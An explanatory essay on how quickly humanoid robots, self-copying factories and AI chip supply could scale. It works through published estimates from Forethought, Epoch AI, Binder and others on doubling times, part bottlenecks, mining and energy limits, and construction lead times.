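The part most likely to run short is the *reducer*, a precision gearbox between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's example has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as those in the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year. Current output would therefore be enough for

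3,000,000/6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

and 2,000,000/4 gives the same limit. This is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that robot makers buy the world's entire supply and other customers get none.

Making robots more dexterous would lower the limit on production. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 *actuators*, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that copying this design could triple the number of reducers per robot. Existing suppliers might also struggle to make enough of the tiny reducers used in fingers. Robots with simple grippers would avoid the problem and could still do a lot of warehouse work and light manufacturing.

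Production of reducers should be easier to scale up than production of chipmaking tools, because reducers need precision of micrometers rather than nanometers and don't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current expansion plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Other parts would then run short. The existing supply of torque sensors, which measure twisting force, would be enough for only 1.25 million humanoids a year, so making 5 million would require four times as many. The 1.25 million figure may be too low, because public data on these parts is scarce.

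Suppose demand surges at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 would then go into building factories. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands. Comparisons with wartime production drives and other sudden surges in demand suggest a higher range of 10–30 million, but they can't show which part would run out first.

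Even the lowest of these ranges could matter for construction. A robot that worked every hour of the year would work 8,760 hours, more than four times as many as a full-time worker. Three million of them could supply as many hours as 13 million people, compared with the 8 million who work in American construction. Charging and repairs would reduce those hours, and robots that work more slowly than people would get less done in each one.

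### Could production grow much faster?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, makes a more optimistic estimate based on the weight of the cars the world produces. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts with 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories were half as efficient at making robots, they could produce

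135 billion × 0.5/80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

which he rounds to a billion. He thinks this might take less than five years, but also says that it could take much longer. Without the car factories, a company whose output doubled every year would need about 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A humanoid has many more motors and joints than a car. A billion of Denain and Rivière's humanoids would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Todd accepts that a particular part might become the bottleneck. In *How quickly could robots scale up*, a LessWrong discussion of his article, he mentions a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production.

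In the same discussion, one commenter guessed that production could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter reasoned that people might reach that rate in five years with a wartime effort, and that superintelligence could get there several times faster. The commenter admitted that they had not carefully accounted for possible biases in this guess.

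For annual production to grow from 16,000 humanoids to a billion within a year, it would have to double about 16 times, or once every 23 days. Tesla needed eight months to build one car factory in Shanghai, so almost all of the growth would have to come from converting existing factories. The claim is less extreme if superintelligence arrives late, when people might already be making 10 million humanoids a year. Production would then have to grow a hundredfold, doubling about every 55 days.

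A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects a much slower rollout, with 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. The speaker points to Waymo, which has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis. Denain and Rivière's plausible range implies faster growth. If the world were making 5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled annually, the total built would pass 100 million around the end of 2034, seven years after the surge began.

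### Why a whole industry has to copy itself

In an *industrial explosion*, physical production grows faster and faster once robots and automated factories can make more robots and factories. In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar treat AI directing human workers as the first stage. The roughly tenfold gain from directing people can happen only once, because people can't double their numbers in a few years, as robots might.

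A single humanoid couldn't make a copy of itself. To make just one of its reducers, it would need hardened steel and a grinding machine. The grinding machine has its own motors, bearings and control chips, and the steel comes from a mill that needs ore and electricity. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect many kinds of machines, spread across a set of factories, to reproduce as a group, with each factory making parts for others. Humanoids would be useful at first because they can use equipment designed for human workers, but most of the machines might eventually look nothing like people.

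Suppose a group of factories uses 1,000 robots and has one power plant, which is running at full capacity. The robots can assemble another 1,000, but the new ones can't do much until the group has a second power plant. If that plant's turbine takes three years to arrive, assembling a robot in an afternoon instead of a day makes no difference. While the group is small, it can buy missing parts from the rest of the economy, but this gets harder as it grows.

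The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, self-replicating robots would at first double in number in about a year. They reach this figure in two ways.

### Estimate 1: how fast factories produce their own value

The first method estimates how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories. American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of *value added*, which is the value of their sales minus what they paid for materials and other supplies. (Forethought's note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all this value added took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would take about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much capital as they already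 have.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores wages, which make up very roughly half of the cost of producing new capital. But robots would probably cost less than human workers and could run the factories day and night. With these adjustments, the estimated doubling time is about two years. They think better management by AI could cut it by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

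The calculation also leaves out some things that can be added with a short formula. Let v be the yearly value added per dollar of capital, s the share of it that goes into new capital, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate

g = s × v − d

and doubles in 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This assumes that new machines start producing as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds. For American manufacturing, v is 2.6/5.4, or 0.48. The table assumes that 10% of capital wears out each year in the last two rows. The right-hand column applies the lower end of Forethought's adjustment for AI management.

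| Assumption | Years to double with today's productivity | Years to double if AI doubles output |
|---|---|---|
| All value added becomes new capital, and nothing wears out | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| All value added becomes new capital, and 10% of capital wears out each year | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Half of value added becomes new capital, and 10% of capital wears out each year | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Compounding makes growth faster than in Forethought's simple division, while wear and other uses for the output make it slower. The share of output reinvested matters most in the left-hand column. If half of the output goes to food, homes or weapons, doubling takes almost five years, because much of the other half goes to replacing worn-out machines.

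Value added can also be misleading because it excludes purchased materials. Suppose a machine factory with $100 million of capital sells $120 million of machines a year and buys $70 million of steel, parts and power. Its value added is $50 million a year, so it seems able to double its capital in two years. But a second factory would need its own materials, so the suppliers must double too. If the suppliers have $200 million of capital, the whole group has $300 million and makes $120 million of machines a year, so doubling takes 2.5 years. Dividing the factory's capital by its value added gives the right doubling time only if suppliers need about as much capital per dollar of value added as the factory does, and power plants need much more than most factories.

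The output is also the wrong mix. American manufacturers make a lot of food, medicine and paper, and a cereal factory can't make grinding machines. Its owner could sell the cereal and buy the machines, but if every owner did this, machine prices would rise sharply and the same money would buy fewer of them.

### Estimate 2: how fast a robot pays for itself

In their second method, Davidson and Hadshar assume humanoid robots that can do every physical job as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and the best AI control would perhaps double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it would earn enough to pay for another in five months.

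They accept that this is too fast, partly because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots and factories had to double in one year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a whole new set of factories, so the factory part of a robot's price would be ten times as high.

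How much this matters depends on f, the share of the robot's price that pays for factories. If the robots double in T years, the cost of making one becomes $100,000 × [(1 − f) + 10f/T], and by then an existing robot has earned $240,000 × T. Setting the two equal gives the doubling time:

| Share of the price that pays for factories (f) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 13 |
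| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 24 |

The share of a robot's price that pays for factories may be fairly large, because it includes the suppliers' factories as well as the robot maker's. Even if factories accounted for the whole price, the doubling time would be only about two years. This fits Davidson and Hadshar's corrected estimate of one to two years. They then reduce it to about a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's cost currently pays for human thinking, which AI could do more cheaply.

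Repairs could lengthen these times. Todd allows a third of a robot's price each year for maintenance, which would lengthen the uncorrected five months to about six. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a car driven 20 hours a day would need 22 times as much maintenance as an average one, or perhaps 220% of its price. If repairing a $100,000 robot cost that much each year, it would earn only $20,000 a year after repairs and take five years to pay for a copy. Cars on rough roads may be a bad comparison for factory robots, and robots might learn to repair each other cheaply.

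The method also assumes today's prices. Millions of robots would push down the price of manual labor, while their owners would bid up the price of parts. For this reason, Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. If the value of a robot's yearly work fell to $120,000 and the cost of making one rose to $200,000, the estimate would rise from five months to 20.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method and say both estimates are very uncertain. In the main text of their note, they favor a doubling time of about a year over a month or a decade, but they end the appendix with "a few years". Doubling could be faster in practice because people would still be helping and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled in about two years when demand was high.

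### Counting every industry

Economists can deal with purchased materials, wear and the mix of machines together by using *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does this with American data on 398 industries. It looks for the mix of industries that could grow fastest if robots and AI did all the work and nothing else about production changed. In that mix, the output of each good must cover three uses:

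x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The vector x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is the goods that industries use up, such as the steel in a machine, and Dx is the replacements for worn-out equipment. K is the buildings and machines each industry needs per dollar of output, so gKx is the new capital needed for everything to grow at the rate g. The solution is the highest g that any mix of industries can sustain. With a single industry that reinvests everything, the equation reduces to g = v − d.

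With free labor and current working hours, this economy would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of the robots and AI chips raises this only to 1.2 years, and making both ten times as expensive raises it to 2.1. Since even free labor helps so little, a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast an economy can double. Binder's $30,000 robot earns back its cost in six weeks, but the economy still needs about a year to reproduce everything else.

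Machinery's share of output would grow from 1.1% today to 17.1%, and construction's from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder assumes at first that nobody consumes any of the growing output. The economy doubles in about 2.2 years in one example that adds construction delays, more expensive mining and energy, and household consumption, with factories running around the clock.

Slow construction has little effect on growth in the model. In a version without consumption or the extra mining and energy costs, output still doubles every 1.4 years even if new buildings take an average of two years to become useful and new equipment takes about five weeks. The economy can double in less time than it takes to finish a factory because builders start more factories every month. At that growth rate, they would have to start about 2.6 times as many buildings as they finish.

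The calculation could still miss a shortage of one particular part, because each of the 398 industries combines many products. An industry average can hide obstacles such as ASML's queue and Zeiss's small number of specialists. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the hardest step. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed and that making more at once can compensate for long lead times, but said he hadn't investigated this in detail.

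The tables may also make growth look too slow, since they describe factories built for people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a mining company pays for lunches, offices, driver cabs and payroll systems that robots wouldn't need.

Binder's agreement with Forethought is weaker evidence than it might seem, because he helped suggest the capital-based method to Davidson and Hadshar, and both analyses used data from the same government agency. But economists reach a similar conclusion with more abstract models. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review these models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise economic growth.

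### From today's factories to self-copying ones

The fastest-growing mix of industries doesn't exist yet, so the first doubling would take longer. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates the change from today's economy with household consumption held at its current level. He tracks electricity because every industry needs it and it is slow to expand. With factories running around the clock and realistic construction delays, electricity output takes about four years to double. The second doubling takes roughly two more years, since by then there are many more machines for making machines.

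Binder's simulated economy has more than 20 million robots in use after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. He finds this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimate of 5–15 million humanoids a year in 2030, allowing for a delay while the first robot factories open. The comparison is loose, because he counts robots in use while they count robots made each year. His simulation also divides the economy into only 71 industries, which is too coarse to show whether gear reducers would run short.

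Epoch AI's figures imply faster initial growth than Forethought's, but both can be right. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million at the end of 2030 means doubling production about every nine months, while Forethought's initial doubling time is a year. People could manage the faster pace at first by taking a tiny share of the steel, motors and factory space used by the rest of the economy. Forethought estimates how fast robots could multiply once they had to reproduce the steel mills and power plants too.

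Robots would contribute little to the growth in their numbers at first. With a doubling time of one year, a million robots that worked only on expanding the robot industry would add another million over the following year. If factories run by people were making 3 million robots a year, those factories would still account for most of the growth. Robots would add as many as those factories once about 3 million of them worked on making more. That would take longer if their owners assigned most of them to warehouses or data centers.

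Some people expect much faster copying. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that small self-reproducing robots could double in number in five weeks, because smaller machines work faster. A whole industry could double that fast only if small machines also sped up steelmaking and power plant construction. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss weekly doublings. In their note, however, Davidson and Hadshar expect such speeds only after robot technology has improved enormously.

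All of these estimates of self-copying robots assume that AI can already control robots well enough to do the work, and none gives the odds that this will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. A person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

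## Whether growth would keep accelerating, and what could stop it

The estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year assumes today's physical technology. If robots and factories never improved, each later doubling would also take about a year, and ten doublings would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand in about ten years. Growth would speed up only if robots and everything needed to build them became easier to make.

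### From learning curves to acceleration

A *learning curve* describes how a product's cost falls as the total number ever made rises. If the costs of a robot and of its share of factories, machines and power plants both halve, the same industry can make twice as many copies of itself in a year, so its growth rate doubles.

Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it borrowed figures from other industries, mostly from work by Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020):

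| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (an investment firm's estimate, without raw data) | 1 |

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy are based on research spending instead of units made, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Forethought treats chips as an outlier and expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles.

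Solar panels fit that range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is about 8 halvings of price over 17 doublings of capacity, or roughly one halving for every two doublings.

Let T be the time the first doubling takes, and k the number of doublings it takes for the growth rate to double. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before, and all of them together, including the first, take

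T × (1 + 2^(−1/k) + 2^(−2/k) + …) = T/(1 − 2^(−1/k))

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (k) | Years for all doublings | Years until a doubling takes six weeks | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 650-fold |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 49,000-fold |

The formula implies infinitely many doublings within a few years, which is impossible, so it can hold only until growth reaches some limit. Acceleration makes little difference at first. If k is 3, the first three doublings take 2.4 years, compared with 3 years without acceleration, but the next seven take only 1.9 years instead of 7.

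These learning curves come from industries that grew slowly. Solar power doubled 17 times in almost fifty years, so engineers had about three years to learn from each doubling, and they also benefited from progress in other fields. If the number of robots doubled every six weeks, a factory would hardly have time to test a new design before the next doubling was over. Some of the improvement attributed to production may have come with time instead. If so, an industry that doubled faster would improve less with each doubling.

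AI might make up for this by learning more from each robot. If it learned ten times as much as human engineers do, the industry would move along the curve as if it had already made ten times as many robots. With k at 3, that would roughly double the growth rate, but only once. Growth would then accelerate as before, unless AI's advantage over human engineers kept widening.

A bigger problem is that everything else the industry needs must get cheaper too. Forethought accepts that another kind of capital could hold back growth if it improves more slowly than robots and has no good substitute. Suppose 20% of the cost of expanding never falls, while the rest follows the curve with k at 3. Each doubling would then take at least a fifth of a year, and thirty doublings would take about ten years instead of five.

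### How short a doubling could get

Forethought estimates how fast a robot population could double by looking at living things. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more conservative comparison, need about six weeks. Forethought therefore puts the shortest doubling time for robots at days or weeks.

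This limit may be too cautious, because evolution didn't select for the fastest possible reproduction. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a factory owner can accept a short-term loss to build infrastructure that speeds up reproduction later, which evolution can't do. On this view, animals show only that such speeds are possible, and machines might reproduce faster.

But the comparison also makes fast growth look easier for robots than it would be. A fruit fly in a laboratory eats food made by other organisms, which is a bit like a robot factory receiving finished motors and chips. Duckweed, a floating plant that can double in under 48 hours, is closer to a self-sufficient industry because it grows from sunlight, air and minerals. But it makes only more duckweed, while an industry also has to make steel, glass and chips. Biology is therefore weak evidence both for a limit on how fast industry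 could grow and for the idea that a whole industry could get near that limit.

Forethought expects the highest speeds in a later stage, *nanotechnology*, when very small machines build a wide range of structures. Smaller objects are faster to build partly because they have more surface area for their volume, so they can take in material faster. A one-millimeter cube has a thousand times as much surface area per unit of volume as a one-meter cube. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the molecular machinery that makes proteins in cells as proof that some manufacturing of this kind is possible. But cells work with a narrow range of materials, and nobody has shown that similar machines could make a turbine or a chip factory.

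Energy also limits how fast growth can go. *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines energy payback time as the time a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. Suppose a solar farm's payback time is one year (an invented figure). If its owner used all its power to build more solar farms, capacity would double in a little over eight months. If other industries took half the power, doubling would take about 17 months. Doubling in weeks would need a power source that takes far less energy to build.

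### Mines that take years to open

Opening a mine can take more than a decade from first exploration, and several years even when the company already knows where the ore is. People often object that an industry that depends on metal therefore can't double every year.

But as with factories, a long lead time doesn't by itself determine the growth rate, because companies can start more mines each year than they finish. If a mine takes three years to open and demand for metal doubles every year, companies have to start eight times as much capacity each year as they open.

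This is expensive because unfinished mines produce nothing. Companies would have seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation. If they spread the cost of each mine evenly over three years, they would spend about 3.4 times as much each year as they would if mines opened instantly. If mines made up 2% of an industry's capital (an invented share), their share of its investment would rise from 2% to about 6%. But if half of the industry's capital, including power plants and fabs, took three years to build, it would need more than twice as much investment to grow at the same rate. An industry that already reinvested everything would have to grow more slowly.

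The plan also depends on predicting demand years ahead. Suppose mining companies start enough mines to meet an eightfold increase in demand over three years, but demand then begins to double every two years instead of every year. After three years, demand has grown only 2.8-fold, and nearly two-thirds of all mining capacity is idle. Investors who remember what happened to turbine makers after the boom of the early 2000s might not take that risk.

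Companies also cannot avoid the first wait. If nobody began opening mines before demand took off, companies would have to rely on existing mines, stockpiles, scrap and substitutes for three years. The same applies to other products that are slow to make, such as EUV tools.

These problems get worse as growth speeds up. With a doubling every three months, companies would have to start over 4,000 times as much mining capacity as they opened. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, give a simple model of such delays. Let g be the growth rate without delays, and D the average time between investing money and having working capital. Their growth rate with delays can be written as

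[√(1 + 4gD) − 1]/(2D)

| Doubling time without delays | With an average delay of 1 year | With an average delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 month | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |

The model lets some projects finish much sooner than average. If every project took exactly three years, a one-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly eleven months. Delays therefore matter only moderately for an industry that doubles every year or two, but an industry could not double in days or weeks, as Forethought imagines, unless construction times fell too.

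### Ore, energy and heat

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that increasing the world's energy production a hundredfold with solar power would take 20 billion tons of copper, at 5.5 tons per megawatt. Known deposits and estimated undiscovered ones total about 6.6 billion tons. The Earth's crust contains far more, but ordinary rock is only about 0.006% copper.

*Ore grade* is the share of a rock that consists of the wanted metal. Copper mines today typically dig ore with a grade of very roughly 0.6%, so they dig about 170 tons of rock for each ton of copper. Getting a ton of copper from ordinary rock would take about 17,000 tons of rock. Getting the missing 13 billion tons of copper that way would mean digging up about 220 trillion tons of rock, enough to cover all the world's land half a meter deep.

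Builders would probably use richer rock first and replace much of the copper with aluminum. Some metals would be harder to replace, such as the gold that electronics makers need. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder still argues in his interview with Moorhouse that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier to growth.

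History partly supports him. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that mining methods have generally improved along with demand, and that it is hard to find a valuable mineral that people have completely used up. But an economy growing at 3% a year takes over twenty years to double, so miners have had decades to find new deposits and invent substitutes. If an industry doubled every year, they would have only one year to do this before it doubled again.

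Energy leaves room for more doublings. People use about 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, while about 5.5 million EJ of sunlight reaches the Earth, according to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. That is about 8,600 times as much, or 13 doublings. If energy use grows at a rate r, it reaches this limit after ln(8,600)/r years:

| Growth in energy use | Years until it equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth |
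|---|---|
| 3% a year | 300 |
| 15% a year | 60 |
| Doubling every year | 13 |

Errors in the starting figures barely change these dates. For example, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for sunlight is about a quarter as large as the one used here, so growth would reach the limit two doublings sooner. In practice, growth would slow well before then, since nobody could cover every ocean, farm and city with perfect solar panels.

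Nuclear fusion could supply far more energy, because the oceans contain enormous amounts of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that reactors could use as fuel. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth has to get warmer to radiate more of it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the planet would reach the boiling point of water, but the heat would become a serious problem long before then.

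The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so an object radiates 1% more heat when its temperature rises by about 0.25%. By a rough calculation that ignores effects such as melting ice, using fusion to add 100 times today's energy use would warm the Earth by about 1°C, and adding 1,000 times would warm it by about 10°C. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the warming at around 25°C if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Solar power adds much less heat because most of the sunlight it captures would have warmed the Earth anyway.

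Forethought uses sunlight to estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If humanoids used 5% of it and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as people had built when Forethought wrote. Reaching that number would take about thirty doublings. Extending the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few days in Forethought's conservative case, a few hours in its middle case and less than a second in its aggressive one. A doubling time of less than a second is implausible, which is a good reason not to extend the curves that far.

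The estimate also leaves out the energy that factories, mines and transport would use. People use about 2,500 watts each, including industrial use. If each robot needed as much, the Earth could support 4 trillion of them, and the industry would reach its limit about five doublings sooner.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output more than 30% higher than in any previous year. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, so an obstacle could rule out Forethought's yearly doubling and still allow explosive growth by their definition.

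They estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all human jobs. They give a 10–33% chance to each of five: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, difficulty making AI do what people want, and statistics that miss the growth. They give a 1–10% chance to each of the other four: research gets harder, people prefer human-made goods and services, past inventions didn't speed up growth, and physics sets limits.

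If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are related, because AI that can get around one obstacle could probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives this century.

Scarce inputs could stop growth from accelerating. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one analysis counts a single new bottleneck over that period, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. A statistical rule for predicting rare events then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. One past case is very little evidence, and the analysis lowers the estimate after examining particular inputs. It estimates that energy use could grow about a thousandfold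 and the area of built-up land almost a hundredfold. If output grew 30% a year, it would take about 18 years to grow a hundredfold.

They also note that China's economy has grown by around 10% a year for long periods and up to 15% in a single year, so explosive growth of 30% a year would be twice a pace that one country has already reached. China's record is weaker evidence for the world economy, because China could buy foreign machines and copy foreign methods, while a world growing at 30% would have to make all its own machines at that pace. Like Binder's model, their review is too coarse to show whether a particular machine would be in short supply.

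Erdil and Besiroglu's discussion of regulation mostly covers rules about AI itself, such as limits on training large models or bans on using AI in courts and hospitals. They expect such rules to delay growth but doubt that governments everywhere could enforce them for decades. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, for example, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning machine exports and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

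That example is about technology spreading abroad, so it is weak evidence of whether voters will accept construction near their homes. A town can refuse a data center without any global agreement. The builders might then go elsewhere, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country that waived its permitting rules would soon have most of the world's industry. If other countries didn't grow, a country that started with 1% of the world's industry and doubled it every year would overtake all the others combined in under seven years. To grow that fast, it would probably have to import turbines and lithography tools in the early years, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell.

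### Inputs that nothing can replace

How much a scarce input limits growth depends on how easily other things can replace it. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is zero if producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, and it rises as replacement gets easier. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula of this kind for tasks that customers want only people to do, but the arithmetic is the same for any input in fixed supply. Let f be the share of spending that goes to the fixed input at the start. If everything else became unlimited and σ is below 1, output could still grow only by a factor of

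(1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that output can grow if f is 10% | Most that output can grow if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No growth | No growth |
| 1/3 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1/2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 215-fold | 46,000-fold |

A small input that nothing can replace can therefore matter more than a large one with good substitutes. *Weak-link* models describe the case where an input has no substitute. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that output in these models falls sharply when a single input is missing, and that economists have recently used them to argue that AI will raise productivity less than its best abilities suggest.

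Two papers apply similar reasoning to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) discusses how rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag behind. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the effect of shortages of human labor, computing power and data depends on how well other inputs can replace them. Neither paper measures how easily other inputs could replace steel, land or power equipment, so they support the logic of the objection but don't show how much such bottlenecks would slow industry.

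Scarcity would also change what people spend money on. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which machines make most goods cheaply but one good, such as land, stays in fixed supply. People who own assets have more to spend on the fixed good, which affects its price. For a data center developer, servers and robots might get cheaper while a site with water and a grid connection gets more expensive.

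The main difficulty in using the table is choosing σ. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between labor and capital in the American economy, but these don't show how easily a chipmaker could find a substitute for a lithography tool, or a grid operator for a transformer. That also depends on how much time they have. A chipmaker with ten years might develop another way to print circuits, but one with a year would probably have to wait for the tool. Growth that doubled output every year would therefore run into shortages that companies might have time to avoid in a slower boom.

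## What faster construction would do to the gap between capability and deployment

Faster construction would greatly narrow the gap between capability and deployment only if lead times make up a large part of it. If they don't, companies would wait almost as long to put new models to work even if AI halved the time it takes to build a fab. How much lead times contribute depends on how many chips a new AI system needs, how many already exist, and what companies ordered before the system arrived.

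### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add about a year to lead times, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The forecast starts from OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and was expanding it by a factor of 2.2 each year.

Epoch AI doesn't show the arithmetic behind the five-year delay, but a simple calculation comes close to it. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five steps of 2.2 times, each of which would normally take a year. Three steps multiply computing power by about ten and add about a year to the lead time, so each step adds about four months. The first step takes 4 months longer than a year, the second 8 months longer, and so on up to 20 months for the fifth. Together the delays come to 60 months, or five years.

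The same method gives much shorter delays with the eight and four months that Epoch AI also mentions.

| Lead time added by each tenfold increase | Total delay | Trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5.1 years | About 2035 |
| 8 months | 3.4 years | About 2033 |
| 4 months | 1.7 years | About 2032 |

If AI halved lead times at every scale, the longest of these delays would fall to about two and a half years. Epoch AI expects that nobody can shorten lead times enough, or soon enough, to prevent a slowdown, though it calls the possible effects of robots and AI-designed projects "very speculative". It is more confident that growth will slow than it is about how much.

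The slowdown could widen the gap between capability and deployment at first. Epoch AI thinks companies could keep multiplying the computing power used for training by five each year for another year or two, by giving training a larger share of their chips. Better models would then keep arriving on schedule, but companies would have a smaller share of their chips left to run them.

The forecast depends on investors waiting to see profits from one step before they pay for the next. If they pay sooner, long lead times needn't slow growth. Epoch AI accepts that investors might commit sooner if they had better ways to predict AI's economic value.

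So far, chip sales don't show the slowdown. In October 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In the simple version above, OpenAI's growth would already have slowed from a factor of 2.2 a year to about 1.8. The test is imperfect because the sales figure covers the whole industry and includes improvements in the chips, and because most of the predicted delay comes later.

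### A tenfold shortage of chips

Suppose AI becomes able to do any desk job as well as a person, and companies would need ten times as many chips as exist to use it for everything they want. (The tenfold figure is hypothetical.) The *stock* of chips, or all those in use, would have to double about 3.3 times.

80,000 Hours estimates that chip output has grown so fast that the total stock of AI computing power roughly doubles every year, with about half of it coming from chips less than a year old. If yearly output stopped growing, the stock would still rise, but by the same amount each year.

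If output keeps doubling every year, the stock of chips does too, and companies have enough after 3.3 years. Reaching that date doesn't require faster fab construction, because chipmakers would have started the necessary fabs before the AI arrived. A fab ordered on the day the AI arrived would open four to five years later, too late to help.

Lead times matter much more if chipmakers didn't expect the demand. Suppose yearly output stays level until the capacity they order on the first day opens L years later, and then doubles every year again. The stock reaches ten times its original size after

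L + log₂(10 − 0.69L) years

The 0.69 is the share of the original stock that chipmakers add each year while output stays level. It is higher than a half because output was still rising during the year before the AI arrived. The calculation also assumes that chips never wear out, software doesn't improve, toolmakers can fill every order, and data centers and power are ready when the chips are.

| What happens to chip output | Years before output grows again (L) | Years until the stock is ten times as large |
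|---|---|---|
| It never stops doubling | 0 | 3.3 |
| Chipmakers build new fabs at today's speed | 4–5 | 6.9–7.7 |
| Chipmakers upgrade existing fabs at today's speed | 2 | 5.1 |
| Only the delivery of equipment takes time | 1–1.5 | 4.2–4.7 |
| People build robots and factories for three years, then robot-run industry takes over | 3 | 6.0 |

If chipmakers had to wait only for equipment delivery, they would save about three years compared with building new fabs today, but only 5 to 11 months compared with upgrading existing ones. The benefit of faster construction therefore depends heavily on whether chipmakers still have old fabs to upgrade.

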